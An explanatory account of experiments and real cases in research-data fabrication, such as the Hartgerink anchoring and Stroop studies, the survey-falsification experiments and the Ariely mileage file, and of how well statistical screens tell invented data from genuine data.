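People who invent data sometimes understate differences instead of exaggerating them. Akhtar-Danesh and Dehghan-Kooshkghazi gave 17 nursing lecturers at McMaster University in Canada the results of a comparison between two groups of nursing students, who had rated their own ability to communicate with patients. The lecturers then invented ratings for 30 students in each group. Many of the invented differences between the groups were too small, although the researchers had expected them to be too large. Only nine of the 17 invented datasets (53%) showed a significant difference, compared with 86% of 2,500 datasets simulated from the real means and standard deviations.

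The psychologists in Hartgerink's experiments made the opposite mistake and invented effects that were too large. This may be because the lecturers' task gave them no hypothesis to support and nothing to gain from a striking result, whereas someone who fabricates a study usually wants it to show something. With only 17 participants, it is also hard to say how common small differences would be among other fabricators.

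### Invented patients in genuine trials

Screening a clinical trial is different because the data come from many hospitals or clinics, called sites, and perhaps only a few of them fabricated data. The screener can compare each site with the others but doesn't know how many did so.

In *Using statistical techniques to detect fraud*, O'Kelly (2004) reports a small test in which three physicians invented depression-scale scores for patients at three sites. The organisers mixed these with data from 18 genuine sites. A statistician who did not know which data were invented, or how much, searched for unusual means and correlations. The statistician identified one of the three fabricated sites and wrongly suspected one genuine site.

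In a larger test published in 2016, TransCelerate BioPharma, a consortium of drug companies, used a real trial on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease with 1,554 patients at 178 sites. Clinicians expert in the disease invented data for 43 patients at seven sites. Analysts examined vital signs, breathing tests, visit dates and reports of side effects. They looked for unusual standard deviations and correlations, repeated values, overused digits, and values suspiciously far from or close to the average. A team of clinicians, statisticians and trial monitors then reviewed the results and devised a rule for flagging sites. TransCelerate also divided the database to imitate trials of different sizes, which gave four versions of the test.

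| Version | Sites in the trial (approximate) | Sites flagged | Fabricated sites caught, out of 7 | Other sites flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2A | 60 | 11 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| 1A | 180 | 28 | 5 | 23 |
| 1 | 180 | 45 | 6 | 39 |

In version 1 the rule flagged 45 sites, including six of the seven with fabricated data. Flagging a quarter of the sites at random would have caught about two of the seven, so the rule did better than chance. The other 39 flagged sites had no planted data, though some may have had problems of their own, since nobody can be sure that every site in a real trial is honest.

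The small amount of data per site helps explain these results. The trial had about nine patients per site, and the clinicians invented only about six at each site they altered. With so few, a genuine site can easily look odd by chance and an altered one can look normal. The fabricators also knew what patients with the disease look like. However, the team devised its rule after reviewing the analyses of this trial, so the rule might do worse on another one.

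### Invented interviews

Survey companies face a similar problem when interviewers fill in questionnaires themselves instead of visiting people. For a German research project on how they do this, Güllner and Porst (2012), in *Identifikation von Fälschungen in Surveys*, gave seven telephone interviewers and nine student assistants short descriptions of real respondents to the German General Social Survey, including their age, sex, home town, education, family and any preferred political party. The 16 participants made up the other answers in 111 interviews and then explained how they had done it.

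Nearly all participants imagined a specific fictional person and worked out the answers from that person's life. One participant first decided whether the person was satisfied with life and then answered the questions accordingly. A telephone interviewer pictured the kind of man she was used to interviewing. Participants seldom based an interview on someone they knew, and some found an imagined person easier.

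*A Method for ex-post Identification of Falsifications in Survey Data* (Winker, Menold and colleagues, 2013) reports the project's main experiment, one of the few in which fabricators had a reason to avoid detection. The researchers recruited 78 students, who each conducted about ten real interviews, and checked recordings of them all. The students then went to a laboratory and invented interviews with people whom other students had interviewed, using only some basic information about those people. They could win a prize if their inventions escaped the screen. The experiment produced 710 genuine interviews and 710 invented ones about the same people.

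The students' invented answers were in some ways too careful. Real respondents more often agreed with statements whatever the content, chose extreme answers, or picked the first or last option on a list, while the students preferred the middle of the scale. The students also saved themselves work by more often choosing answers that let them skip later questions and less often using the option "other, please specify".

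The students greatly underestimated how politically active the real respondents had been. As traps, the questionnaire included nonexistent words in a vocabulary test and fictitious titles in a list of magazines. The invented respondents more often claimed to know these words and read these magazines than the real ones did. Only the share of unanswered questions showed no significant difference.

None of these signs was reliable alone, because genuine and invented interviews overlapped too much on each of them. Winker and colleagues therefore combined them in a cluster analysis, a method that sorts cases into groups with similar values. They entered each student's genuine and invented interviews as if they came from two different interviewers, which gave 156 cases. The program then divided these into two groups, with no information about which were genuine. The suspicious group contained nine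 of the 78 honest cases, a false positive rate of 12%. It also contained 61 of the 78 fabricated cases, a sensitivity of 78%, so 17 students' fabrications went undetected.

The method worked better when students were paid by the hour. It caught 84% of the fabricated cases and cleared 95% of the honest ones, compared with 75% and 85% among students who earned a fixed sum per interview. Hourly pay gave everyone a reason to spend longer on the questionnaire, and the genuine and invented answers then differed more clearly. In a real survey, hourly pay might also change how many interviewers fabricate, but the experiment could not measure this because it required every student to fabricate.

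Winker and colleagues argue that even an interviewer who knew all the signs would find it very difficult to reproduce their joint pattern, especially if the screen compares interviewers with one another instead of with a fixed standard. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it. With feedback, Neuringer's students learned to satisfy as many as ten statistics at once, though in a much simpler task.

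The method might also work less well in the field, where far fewer than half of the interviewers fabricate, though a simulation by members of the project suggested that it would improve as the share of fabricators fell. Walzenbach (2021), in *Do Falsifiers Leave Traces?*, however, concludes from the literature that cluster analyses often flag many honest interviewers when fabrication is rare and each interviewer completes few interviews. She also objects that students in a laboratory may not behave like interviewers who cheat at work. Studies disagree even about basic signs, such as whether fabricators leave more or fewer questions unanswered than real respondents do.

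Evidence from actual fraud is scarce, but some of it is encouraging. Schwanhäuser, Sakshaug and Kosyakova (2022), in *How to Catch a Falsifier*, examined a German survey of refugees with 98 interviewers, three of whom had invented interviews. They combined 32 signs of fabrication, many of which were also used in the laboratory experiments. Others, such as interview length and missing telephone numbers, came from records that a finished dataset may not include. Their best methods identified all three fabricators and wrongly flagged two other interviewers, who had each conducted fewer than five interviews.

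This success depended on the threshold. One method added up the signs and flagged interviewers who scored more than 2 standard deviations above the average. When Schwanhäuser and colleagues raised the threshold to 2.25, the method missed two of the three fabricators, including one who had submitted 289 invented interviews. The survey company's routine checks had already caught that interviewer. The study would have counted any fabricator nobody had caught as honest, so it cannot show how many skilled fabricators the methods miss.

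## Two experiments in which psychologists fabricated data for a reward

A team at Tilburg University in the Netherlands paid psychologists to fabricate the results of two classic psychology experiments, then tried to tell the fabricated data from genuine data. These fabricators had both expertise and, like the German students, a reward for avoiding detection. *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (Hartgerink, Voelkel and colleagues, 2019) describes the team's two experiments, which also form a chapter of Hartgerink's thesis.

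The genuine data came from Many Labs, a series of projects in which many laboratories repeated the same experiments and published the results. Nobody can prove that none of these data were fabricated, but the team trusted them because so many people shared the work that a single fabricator had little to gain, and because every laboratory knew from the start that its files would be public.

### Summary statistics for four anchoring studies

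Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether African countries made up more or less than an arbitrary percentage of the United Nations, then asked them to estimate the actual percentage. The estimates averaged 25% when the arbitrary figure was 10%, and 45% when it was 65%.

In Many Labs, 36 laboratories had tested anchoring with four questions: the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States. Some people saw a low anchor and others a high one. Hartgerink and colleagues calculated the mean and standard deviation of the answers separately for men and women under each anchor. This gave four groups per question and sixteen per laboratory.

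The researchers emailed 1,000 psychologists who had recently published a paper and invited them to fabricate results. Participants could claim a $30 gift card, and the three whose fabrication was hardest to detect would receive another $50. Participants knew that the researchers would check their data with statistical methods, but not which ones. By the end of recruitment, the researchers had 39 fabricated datasets.

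Each participant invented 16 means and 16 standard deviations for groups of 25 people. The results had to show an anchoring effect, no difference between men and women, and no interaction, so the anchor had to affect both sexes equally. A spreadsheet calculated the significance tests as participants typed and showed a checkmark when the results supported the hypotheses. Participants could therefore see some of the p-values that the team would later examine.

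The table shows how the screens performed. The counts are the sets that each screen flagged at a significance threshold of .01.

| Screen | AUROC | Fabricated sets flagged, out of 39 | Genuine sets flagged, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed Fisher method, sex differences | 0.501 | 12 | 6 |
| Reversed Fisher method, interactions | 0.516 | 11 | 8 |
| Variance analysis, all groups pooled, standard deviation as measure | 0.264 | 0 | 0 |
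| Variance analysis, all groups pooled, range as measure | 0.544 | 39 | 36 |
| Variance analysis, similar groups only, standard deviation as measure | 0.761 | 9 | 0 |
| Variance analysis, similar groups only, range as measure | 0.827 | 9 | 0 |
| Combined test, as planned | 0.580 | 19 | 16 |
| Best combined test | 0.684 | 25 | 15 |

#### Results that should show no effect

The reversed Fisher method tests for too many p-values close to 1. It seemed promising because an excess of such p-values had helped expose real fabricators. John Carlisle found such an excess in trials by the Japanese anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii, and journals eventually retracted 183 of Fujii's papers. The reversed Fisher method gives a p-value of .036 when applied to just five of Fujii's comparisons between groups that should have differed only by chance.

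In the anchoring experiment, the method performed almost exactly as well as guessing, with AUROCs of 0.501 and 0.516, because the psychologists did not make the sexes too similar. At a threshold of .01, it should have flagged about 1% of the genuine datasets, but it flagged 17% for sex differences and 22% for interactions. The method requires independent p-values, and Hartgerink and colleagues warn that the four from one participant may not be independent.

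They suggest that participants avoided the expected mistake because they could see these results directly. In the Stapel and Förster cases, the anomalies were in patterns across several results, which a fabricator is less likely to check. The experiment shows that the method can fail on p-values that fabricators can see directly, but it did not test whether psychologists would also get patterns across several results right.

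#### Standard deviations

Variance analysis tests whether standard deviations are too similar to have come from random samples. In a sample of 25 people from a normal distribution, the standard deviation typically differs from its true value by about 14% (1/√50). A fabricator who varies the means may forget to vary the standard deviations.

The team had planned to pool all sixteen variances, but later called it unrealistic to treat guesses about miles and births as equally variable. The pooled analysis did worse than chance and flagged nothing when it used the standard deviation to measure spread, but it flagged every set when it used the range, the gap between the largest and smallest standardised variance.

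A better version grouped only the variances of men and women who had answered the same question after the same anchor. Its AUROC was 0.761 using the standard deviation and 0.827 using the range. With either measure, it flagged the same nine of the 39 fabricated sets, missed the other 30, and flagged no genuine sets. Hartgerink and colleagues consider this their best result.

The true false positive rate may be higher than the observed zero. If it were 8%, there would still be a 5% chance of flagging none of 36 genuine sets. The researchers also tried 28 versions, most of them after seeing the planned analysis fail, so the better version's score may partly reflect luck.

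Adding more tests did not help. The planned combination of variance analysis with the two reversed Fisher tests had an AUROC of 0.58. The best of three later combinations reached 0.684, still below the better variance analysis alone, because the uninformative tests diluted the informative one. The planned combination, which hardly separated fabricated from genuine data, also determined who won the extra $50.

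#### Effect sizes

The participants did worse at imitating the anchoring effect they were supposed to find, which they made too large. The median effect was r = .891 in the fabricated data and .661 in the genuine data. At these medians, the anchor explains 79% of the variance in people's answers (r²) in the fabricated data and 44% in the genuine data.

Effect size distinguished fabricated from genuine results with an AUROC between 0.734 and 0.755, depending on the question. These values understate how unusual many of the fabrications were. For the Chicago question, 25 of the 39 fabricated effects were larger than all 36 genuine ones. For the other three questions, the counts were 23, 21 and 26.

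A screen that flagged any effect larger than the genuine maximum would therefore have caught between 54% and 67% of the fabrications on a single question. If another genuine laboratory resembled the first 36, it would have about a 1 in 37 chance of exceeding them all, so the false positive rate would be around 3%. The variance analysis caught 23%. Hartgerink and colleagues call the two methods comparable, and their AUROCs are, but a screener who wanted few false positives would have done better with effect sizes.

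Participants who did not exaggerate the effect tended to understate it, which lowered the AUROCs. For the Chicago question, the 25 extreme fabrications contribute 0.641 to the AUROC of 0.734, so the remaining 14 must have been larger than a randomly chosen genuine effect in only about 26% of comparisons. For the other questions, this figure is between 26% and 43%. A screen that flagged unusually small effects as well as large ones might have caught some of these participants, but the researchers looked only for large ones.

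Many Labs was an unusually good source of comparison data because its laboratories published their results whatever they found. Journals favour striking results, so effects in the ordinary literature are often inflated. Hartgerink and colleagues warn that fabricated data with exaggerated effects would stand out less when compared with that literature. They recommend taking comparison data from large replication projects when available.

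#### How precise the results are

The published confidence intervals make this experiment look more precise than it was. For an AUROC of 0.501, Hartgerink and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.468 to 0.535. With 39 fabricated and 36 genuine sets, the interval should run from about 0.37 to 0.63, nearly four times as wide.

The other intervals in the anchoring experiment are too narrow by a similar factor. This would happen if the analysis counted each set sixteen times, once for every group of respondents. Such an error would not change the AUROCs, but it means the gap between 0.761 and 0.827 could easily be due to chance.

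### Individual-level data for a Stroop experiment

In a Stroop experiment, people see the name of a colour and must say what colour the letters are. They respond more slowly when the word and the colour conflict than when they match, for example when "red" appears in green letters. In the second experiment, each psychologist was asked to fabricate records for 25 fictional people. Each record contained the mean and standard deviation of that person's response times for matching words and for conflicting words, so a dataset had 100 numbers.

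In their grant proposal, *The value of statistical tools to detect data fabrication*, Hartgerink, Wicherts and van Assen (2016) planned to have twenty researchers who had published on the Stroop task fabricate data in 45 minutes. Only two of the 80 such researchers they contacted took part, so the team emailed another 1,659 people in psychology departments at Dutch universities.

A fault in the survey software then let in more participants than intended, and the experiment ended with 28 fabricated datasets. The team also dropped the time limit, so participants could work on their data until they were interviewed about how they had fabricated it. Each received €100, and the three whose data were hardest to detect received another €100. The 21 genuine datasets used for comparison came from Many Labs.

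| Screen | AUROC |
|---|---|
| First digits of means (Benford's law) | 0.024 and 0.039 |
| First digits of standard deviations (Benford's law) | 0.156 and 0.553 |
| Last digits | 0.383 to 0.511 |
| Correlation between means for matching and conflicting words | 0.714 |
| Correlation between means and standard deviations | 0.818 and 0.833 |
| Effect size | 0.981 |
| Variance analysis | 1 and 1 |
| Combined test | 0.959 |

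#### Digits

The team correctly predicted in the proposal that Benford's law would not help. Response times cover too small a range, since nobody can respond in under 50 milliseconds and few people take longer than 2,000. When applied to means, the test flagged all 28 fabricated datasets and all 21 genuine ones.

The fabricated means followed Benford's law more closely than the genuine ones, so the AUROCs are close to zero, and an analyst who relied on the law would have suspected the wrong people almost every time. The fabricated means were also larger and more spread out, which may have changed their first digits.

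The last digits of the fabricated numbers were about as evenly distributed as those of the genuine ones. Hartgerink and colleagues had expected people to be bad at inventing evenly distributed digits, as many of Mosimann's participants had been. The last-digit test flagged at most two fabricated datasets, and it also flagged two genuine ones.

This may be partly because each test used only 25 numbers, half the minimum that Hartgerink recommends. Diekmann's fourth-digit test caught nearly all of his students, but they had each supplied 63 coefficients on average. A larger Stroop dataset might have revealed uneven digits, although the AUROCs here show no sign of them.

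#### Correlations

The researchers checked four correlations: between the means for matching and conflicting words, between the standard deviations for the two kinds of word, and between the mean and standard deviation within each kind. They used the genuine datasets to estimate the normal range of each correlation and then measured how far every dataset lay from the centre.

The correlations between means and standard deviations distinguished fabricated from genuine datasets well, with AUROCs of 0.818 and 0.833. Slower responses are usually more variable, and the participants often failed to reproduce this pattern. Few of their correlations were higher than all the genuine ones, so most of the unusual ones were probably too low. The Iranian medical staff, in contrast, had made the correlation between height and weight too high.

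The result for the two standard deviations is uncertain. Hartgerink and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.549 for them, but also state that the four correlations had AUROCs of up to 0.842. They give separate results for participants who did and did not use random number generators, and these cover two versions of the standard deviation test. The results average 0.549 for one version and 0.842 for the other, so the lower figure may come from a version that the team had meant to replace.

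#### Variance and effect size

Variance analysis ranked the fabricated dataset as more suspicious than the genuine one in all 588 possible pairs. Real people's standard deviations were larger on average, and differed more from person to person, than those in the fabricated data. Hartgerink and colleagues do not expect perfect separation in other samples.

Effect size did almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.981. Only three of the 28 fabricated effects fell within the range of the genuine ones, and most of the others were too large. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but added it because of the results of the anchoring experiment.

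The way they measured the effect helps to explain why exaggeration is easy. The effect size comes from a t-test on how much each person slows down:

r = √[t² / (t² + df)]

where df is one less than the number of people. Suppose that 25 people slow down by 50 milliseconds on average. If their individual slowdowns have a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, t is 5 and r is .71. If the standard deviation is 25 milliseconds, t is 10 and r is .90. The average slowdown is equally believable in both cases, but in the second the fictional people resemble one another more. A fabricator can therefore choose a reasonable average and still produce an effect that is much too strong.

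### Why fixed thresholds failed

An AUROC measures only how well a screen ranks datasets against one another. Someone screening a single suspect dataset usually needs a fixed rule instead, such as flagging anything with a p-value below .01. In the Stroop experiment, that rule would have flagged all 49 datasets, because the largest p-value was .006 in the variance analysis and .003 in the combined test.

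Variance analysis assumes normally distributed data with one true variance, and response times do not fit that model. Some people respond steadily and others erratically, and an occasional lapse of attention produces a very slow response. Genuine data therefore also conflict with the model, so a small p-value does not show that anyone fabricated data. The ranking can still be informative, just as a scale that adds five kilograms to every reading still shows which of two boxes is heavier.

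It is harder to explain why the p-values were small instead of large. Real differences between people should make standard deviations vary more than the model predicts, so a test for excessive similarity should give p-values near 1. In the anchoring experiment, too, pooling miles with births should have made the variances look far too different, yet the range-based version of the test flagged all 75 sets as too similar. Hartgerink and colleagues blame violated assumptions but do not explain how these produced small p-values, so their figures are poor evidence that genuine standard deviations are too uniform.

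The combined test had the same problem because it included the variance analysis. It used Fisher's method to merge ten p-values: two from variance analysis, four from last digits and four from correlations. Fisher's method adds up −2 ln(p) for all the tests, so a very small p-value adds a lot to the total. Two p-values of .0001 and eight ordinary ones of .5 give a total of 47.9 and a combined p-value of about .0004. If variance analysis gives every dataset a tiny p-value, the combined test is likely to flag every dataset too.

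A fixed threshold worked better for the anchoring data when the researchers compared only men and women who had answered the same question after the same anchor. Those two groups could plausibly have the same true variance, so the model's assumption of equal variance was roughly right and no genuine set failed. But a screener has to know the subject to judge which groups are likely to have the same variance.

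Hartgerink and colleagues therefore give no general cut-off for any of their methods. They advise screeners to run the same test on genuine data about the same subject and compare the suspect dataset's result with those results. They also criticise Carlisle for applying his test to about 5,000 clinical trials in 2017 without first validating it more widely. In their view, exposing one fabricator with a method does not show how often that method would flag honest researchers.

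For the Stroop data, following this advice means using variance analysis to compare a dataset with genuine ones, instead of testing it against the variation expected from sampling. The method's model of chance was wrong, so it was informative only because the team also had 21 genuine datasets.

### Random number generators

If screens work because people misjudge chance, fabricators who use a random number generator should be harder to catch. Eleven of the 39 participants in the anchoring experiment and 19 of the 28 in the Stroop experiment said they had used a generator, which allows a rough check. The table gives the AUROC of each screen for these participants and for the rest.

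| Experiment and screen | Used a generator | Did not use one |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring: effect size, San Francisco to New York | 0.553 | 0.817 |
| Anchoring: effect size, Chicago | 0.641 | 0.771 |
| Anchoring: effect size, Mount Everest | 0.578 | 0.800 |
| Anchoring: effect size, births | 0.641 | 0.800 |
| Anchoring: best variance analysis | 0.780 | 0.845 |
| Stroop: effect size | 0.985 | 0.974 |
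| Stroop: variance analysis | 1 | 1 |
| Stroop: correlation between means | 0.662 | 0.825 |
| Stroop: mean and standard deviation, matching words | 0.850 | 0.751 |
| Stroop: mean and standard deviation, conflicting words | 0.802 | 0.899 |
| Stroop: combined test | 0.957 | 0.963 |

In the anchoring experiment, participants who had used a generator exaggerated their effects less than those who had not, and the effect-size screen averaged 0.604 for users and 0.797 for non-users. In the Stroop experiment, users were about as easy to detect as non-users on effect size, variance and the combined test. They were harder to detect on some correlations and easier on others.

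These comparisons cannot show how using a random number generator affects the data, because participants chose whether to use one, and those who did may have known more about statistics or put in more effort. The researchers had not planned the comparison, and they considered the groups in the anchoring experiment too small for a significance test. With 11 users and 36 genuine sets, an AUROC of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 0.8, which includes the non-users' average.

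People can also use a generator in very different ways. One person might draw every response of every fictional participant, while another adds a little noise to averages chosen by hand. Both must still decide how strong the effect should be and how much people should differ, and most of the Stroop fabrications failed on those choices. In their proposal, Hartgerink and colleagues had thought it plausible that simulated data would pass tests of single variables because it would contain enough sampling error. But variance analysis, which is such a test, caught people who used a generator and people who didn't equally well.

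### How the participants worked

Voelkel interviewed the participants in the Stroop experiment in early 2017 and kept their identities from the rest of the team. The plan was to ask participants which software they had used, whether they had followed a strategy, whether they had paid attention to how the finished data looked, and whether they knew of any statistical tools for detecting fabrication.

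Besides the 19 who used random number generators, some participants started from real data, including the public Many Labs files. Some said in interviews that they thought this would make their datasets harder to detect. The researchers did not test that belief separately, but variance analysis distinguished every fabricated dataset from the genuine ones, including those built from real data.

Hartgerink and colleagues argue that copying from public data can make a fabricator easier to catch, because others can find the original data. They cite the case of Michael LaCour, an American political scientist. In 2015 three researchers showed that data in one of LaCour's studies looked almost like a simple transformation of an existing dataset, which they obtained and compared with his.

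The team planned to have two people independently code the interviews for how each participant had fabricated data, then look for combinations of methods that led to detection or avoided it. Hartgerink (2017) reports in *Understanding data fabrication* that this project stopped for lack of time, although the transcripts are public. In the published results, only the comparison of random number generators connects the participants' methods with their chances of detection.

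The participants' situation also differed from that of a researcher committing fraud. They volunteered, risked nothing if the team detected the fabrication, and had to invent only one piece of research each. A real fabricator might take more care because a career is at stake, or less care because few people check. Participants' spreadsheets showed them which numbers to supply and whether these supported the hypotheses, which a real fabricator would have to work out alone.

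The subject of the study also matters, because anchoring answers run into the hundreds or thousands, and Hartgerink and colleagues suspect that such numbers are harder to invent convincingly than small ones. Ratings on a short scale might be easier or harder to fabricate, but they would allow consistency tests such as GRIM, which the team could not apply to the anchoring data.

### Objections to the design

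Some critics considered it unethical to ask scientists to commit one of the most widely condemned acts in science, even as an exercise. Hartgerink and colleagues cite, as an example, the social psychologist Naomi Ellemers's inaugural lecture as Distinguished University Professor at Utrecht University (SCOOP, *Inaugural lecture Naomi Ellemers*). The worry is that people who have practised fabrication, and been paid for it, might find it easier to do in their own work.

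Hartgerink and colleagues reply that they had no good alternative. Nobody knows enough about how researchers fabricate data to simulate it realistically, and data from known fraud cases come only from people who confessed or were caught. A screen tested on those cases might look much better than it is, because the sample leaves out the fabrications that the screen would miss.

An ethics board at Tilburg approved the research, although the original application for the Stroop experiment did not cover the second round of invitations. To limit harm, the team reminded participants afterwards that professional organisations, universities and funders condemn fabrication. They based the reminder on a 2008 finding that moral reminders reduce dishonesty, but they acknowledge that a later replication by many laboratories cast doubt on that finding.

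Some participants said they felt uneasy at first, and none contacted the team afterwards to report feeling conflicted. This is only weak evidence that the exercise did no harm, because people who had become more willing to fabricate data would have no reason to say so, and the researchers did not follow up on participants' later work.

Another objection is that fabricators could run the published tests on their own data and keep changing it until it passes. Hartgerink and colleagues accept this risk and admit that their work might start a competition between fabricators and screeners. They still prefer openness, because if the methods were secret, fewer people could investigate a fabricator who found a way around them.

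## What individual records reveal about computer-generated data

Individual records contain at least as much information as any summary of them, and they usually allow far more checks. Hunter, Aberoumand and colleagues (2023), in *Development of the Individual Participant Data (IPD) Integrity Tool*, collected 120 published integrity checks for clinical trials. Of these, 48 require individual records and another 18 are more thorough with them.

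A simple simulation contains only the features its programmer thought of. Genuine records also depend on how people answer questions, how instruments behave and when clinics are open.

### Features that simple simulations leave out

People who report a large number often estimate it. A driver whose odometer reads 17,498 miles may well write 17,500, so genuine answers pile up on round numbers, a pattern called heaping. By contrast, only about 1% of the whole numbers produced by a random number generator end in 00. Simonsohn's "number-bunching" test measures how often whole values, rather than single digits, recur within a dataset.

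Values go missing when respondents skip questions, patients miss appointments or laboratories lose samples. These gaps tend to cluster, since a patient too ill to attend misses every measurement due that day. A simulation fills every cell unless its programmer removes some, and values removed at random do not cluster. In *Efficacy and safety of moxifloxacin in community acquired pneumonia*, an observational study, the organisers considered fabrication the greatest risk to their data and treated unusually few missing values at a clinic as a warning sign.

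Real data also contain extreme values. Some belong to unusual people, and others are mistakes such as a misplaced decimal point. Simulations often use a normal distribution, in which only about one value in 16,000 lies more than four standard deviations from the mean. A variable simulated this way for a few hundred people will therefore rarely contain such a value.

Variables are linked when they share a cause or when one limits the other. Height and weight both depend on body size, and a patient's discharge date cannot precede the admission date. Thirty variables form 435 pairs, and generating each variable independently removes every link among them. Hunter and colleagues checked 73 trials with individual records and excluded three for problems that included a lack of association between variables known to be closely correlated.

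Two measurements of the same person rarely agree exactly, because the instrument, the person and the care taken all vary. If true differences between people have variance T, and each measurement adds an independent error with variance E, the correlation between the two measurements is

r = T / (T + E)

If the true scores have a standard deviation of 20 and the error has one of 10, the correlation between repeated measurements is 400/500, or .80. A simulation that draws the two measurements independently will give a correlation near zero, while one that copies the first and adds a little noise will give a correlation too close to 1. *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management*, a review, describes a check that flags repeated measurements that agree too closely.

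Dates can also reveal fabricated clinical records, because many clinics close at weekends but two in seven randomly drawn dates fall on a Saturday or Sunday. Kirkwood and Hackshaw (2011), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials*, wrote programs to check for weekend and holiday dates, among other anomalies. Records also differ between sites, because each site has its own staff, habits and flow of patients. The pneumonia study checked for clinics that enrolled several patients on one day or whose patients all had the same pattern of follow-up visits.

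Genuine data can lack any of these features. A machine does not round to the nearest hundred, and an honest analyst may remove outliers or fill in missing answers before sharing a file. Ordinary mistakes also trigger the checks. Hunter and colleagues found at least one possible problem in 57 of their 73 trials, but most of these problems were minor or honest errors that the investigators could resolve.

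In a separate test, a reviewer used the tool on 13 datasets without knowing which were suspect. The reviewer identified all five with known problems and cleared the other eight. Journal editors had supplied the five problem datasets, so the tool might do worse on fabrications that nobody has noticed.

### Fabricated tumour samples

Cancer cells often gain or lose stretches of DNA, which changes how many copies they have of the affected genes. In *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data*, Bradshaw and Payne (2021) tested whether classifiers, programs that learn to sort cases from labelled examples, could recognise fabricated tumour data. They used copy-number measurements of 17,156 genes from 100 real uterine tumours.

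The researchers made fake samples in three ways, 50 at a time. The first method gave each gene a random value between its lowest and highest real values. The second, resampling, picked one of the real values for each gene, independently of the other genes. The third, imputation, started from a real sample and replaced all its values in stages with predictions from a program designed to fill gaps in data.

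For each method, Bradshaw and Payne trained five kinds of classifier on half of the real and fake samples and tested them on the other half, which contained 50 real samples and 25 fakes. They repeated this 50 times with new fakes. A classifier that labeled every sample real would be right 67% of the time.

| Fabrication method | Accuracy using gene values, worst to best classifier | Accuracy using digit frequencies, worst to best classifier |
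|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 72% to 98% | 97% to 100% |
| Resampling | 58% to 74% | 85% to 99% |
| Imputation | 66% to 100% | 96% to 100% |

Resampled tumours were the hardest to detect from gene values. The best classifier's accuracy and F1 score (a measure that combines missed fakes with false alarms) imply that it caught about 11 of the 25 fakes and wrongly flagged five or six of the 50 real samples. Another classifier labelled every sample as real. Each resampled value came from a real tumour, so no single gene looked odd, but resampling had removed the links between genes. Two neighbouring genes on chromosome 1, which tumours usually gain or lose together, had a correlation of 1.0 in the real data and almost none in the resampled data.

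The classifiers had only 75 samples to learn from, each with 17,156 values. Bradshaw and Payne therefore reduced each sample to 20 numbers: the frequency of each digit from 0 to 9 in the first and in the second decimal place. With these as input, four of the five classifiers reached at least 95% on the resampled tumours.

One likely reason digits reveal missing links between genes is that resampled tumours are too average. When a real tumour gains a long stretch of chromosome, many neighbouring genes have similar values, and some digits become unusually common in that sample. A resampled tumour mixes values from the whole collection, so a digit with an average frequency of 10% would vary between samples by only about 0.2 percentage points, or √(0.1 × 0.9 / 17,156). Bradshaw and Payne did find that digit frequencies varied less among the fakes than among the real samples.

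Imputation preserved the links much better, with a correlation of .97 for the two neighbouring genes. The imputed samples lay among the real ones on a plot of overall similarity, but four of the five classifiers still identified every sample correctly from the gene values. Fabricated data can thus match genuine data on the features an analyst would think to plot and still differ in ways that a trained classifier detects.

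The classifiers learned the normal digit frequencies from real tumour data, so the method is a reference comparison. It does not assume that the data follow Benford's law, the assumption that ruined the Benford test on the Stroop data.

However, the classifiers trained on fakes made by the same method as the test fakes, an advantage screeners rarely have. The experiment did not measure how well a classifier trained on one method would recognise fakes made by another, and Bradshaw and Payne acknowledge that subtler methods exist. They also looked for data from papers retracted for fraud, but much of what they found was incomplete or in awkward formats.

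### Mileages in a study of honesty

The car mileages that Data Colada analysed came from a 2012 paper by Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman. They claimed that people report more honestly if they sign a promise of honesty before filling in a form rather than after. In an experiment with 13,488 customers of an American car insurer, those who signed at the top of the form reported driving about 2,400 more miles (10.3%) than those who signed at the bottom.

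In 2020 the five authors and two colleagues published six failed attempts to replicate the paper's other results. They also noticed that the two groups of customers had differed by about 15,000 miles in the odometer readings the insurer had collected long before the experiment. They suspected that the randomisation had failed, and they posted the data. A team of anonymous researchers downloaded the file and found most of the evidence that Data Colada published in August 2021.

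For the first car on each policy, 1,339 customers had driven between 45,000 and 50,000 miles since the earlier reading, and none had driven more than 50,000. The distances were spread evenly up to that limit, whereas genuine distances would peak at moderate values and have a long tail of heavy drivers. *Fabrication in a study about honesty* (2024), a re-analysis of the file, also reports that mileage had about the same average and spread for all four cars, although a household's main car usually covers more miles than the others.

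Readers of the paper could not have seen this pattern because the published outcome was each customer's average over all their cars, and averaging several evenly spread numbers produces values that bunch in the middle. The absence of round numbers was also visible only in the individual odometer readings.

The earlier readings contained a second fabrication. In the column for the first car, 6,744 entries were in the font Calibri and 6,744 were in Cambria. The Calibri readings had the usual surplus of round numbers, but the Cambria readings did not. Each of the 22 Calibri customers with four cars could be matched to a Cambria customer whose four readings were all higher by less than 1,000 miles.

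Data Colada concluded that someone had duplicated the Calibri records and added a random number of up to 1,000 to each reading, perhaps to disguise the copying. They ran a million simulations that divided customers between the fonts as evenly as possible, and none produced two halves as similar as those in the file. The fonts were preserved only because the posted file was a spreadsheet; a plain text file would have kept the near-identical records without the fonts that helped locate them.

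The file does not show who fabricated the data. Ariely was the only author in contact with the insurer, and Data Colada listed Ariely, someone in his laboratory, and someone at the insurer as possibilities. Ariely has denied fabricating the data. It is also unclear how the fabricator created the difference between the two groups. The 2024 re-analysis found a procedure that closely reproduces the figures, but other procedures might too. The journal has retracted the paper.

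### Feelings in a canvassing study

In 2014 Michael LaCour and Donald Green reported in *Science* that a conversation of about 20 minutes with a gay canvasser made voters warmer towards gay people for more than a year. Voters rated their feelings on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100 at the start and again in later surveys.

Suspicion came partly from evidence outside the data. When David Broockman and Joshua Kalla ran a pilot for a follow-up study, far fewer people responded than LaCour had reported for his own study. They contacted the survey firm they thought he had used, which said it had no knowledge of the project. In *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)*, Broockman, Kalla and Aronow (2015) then examined the data file he had posted.

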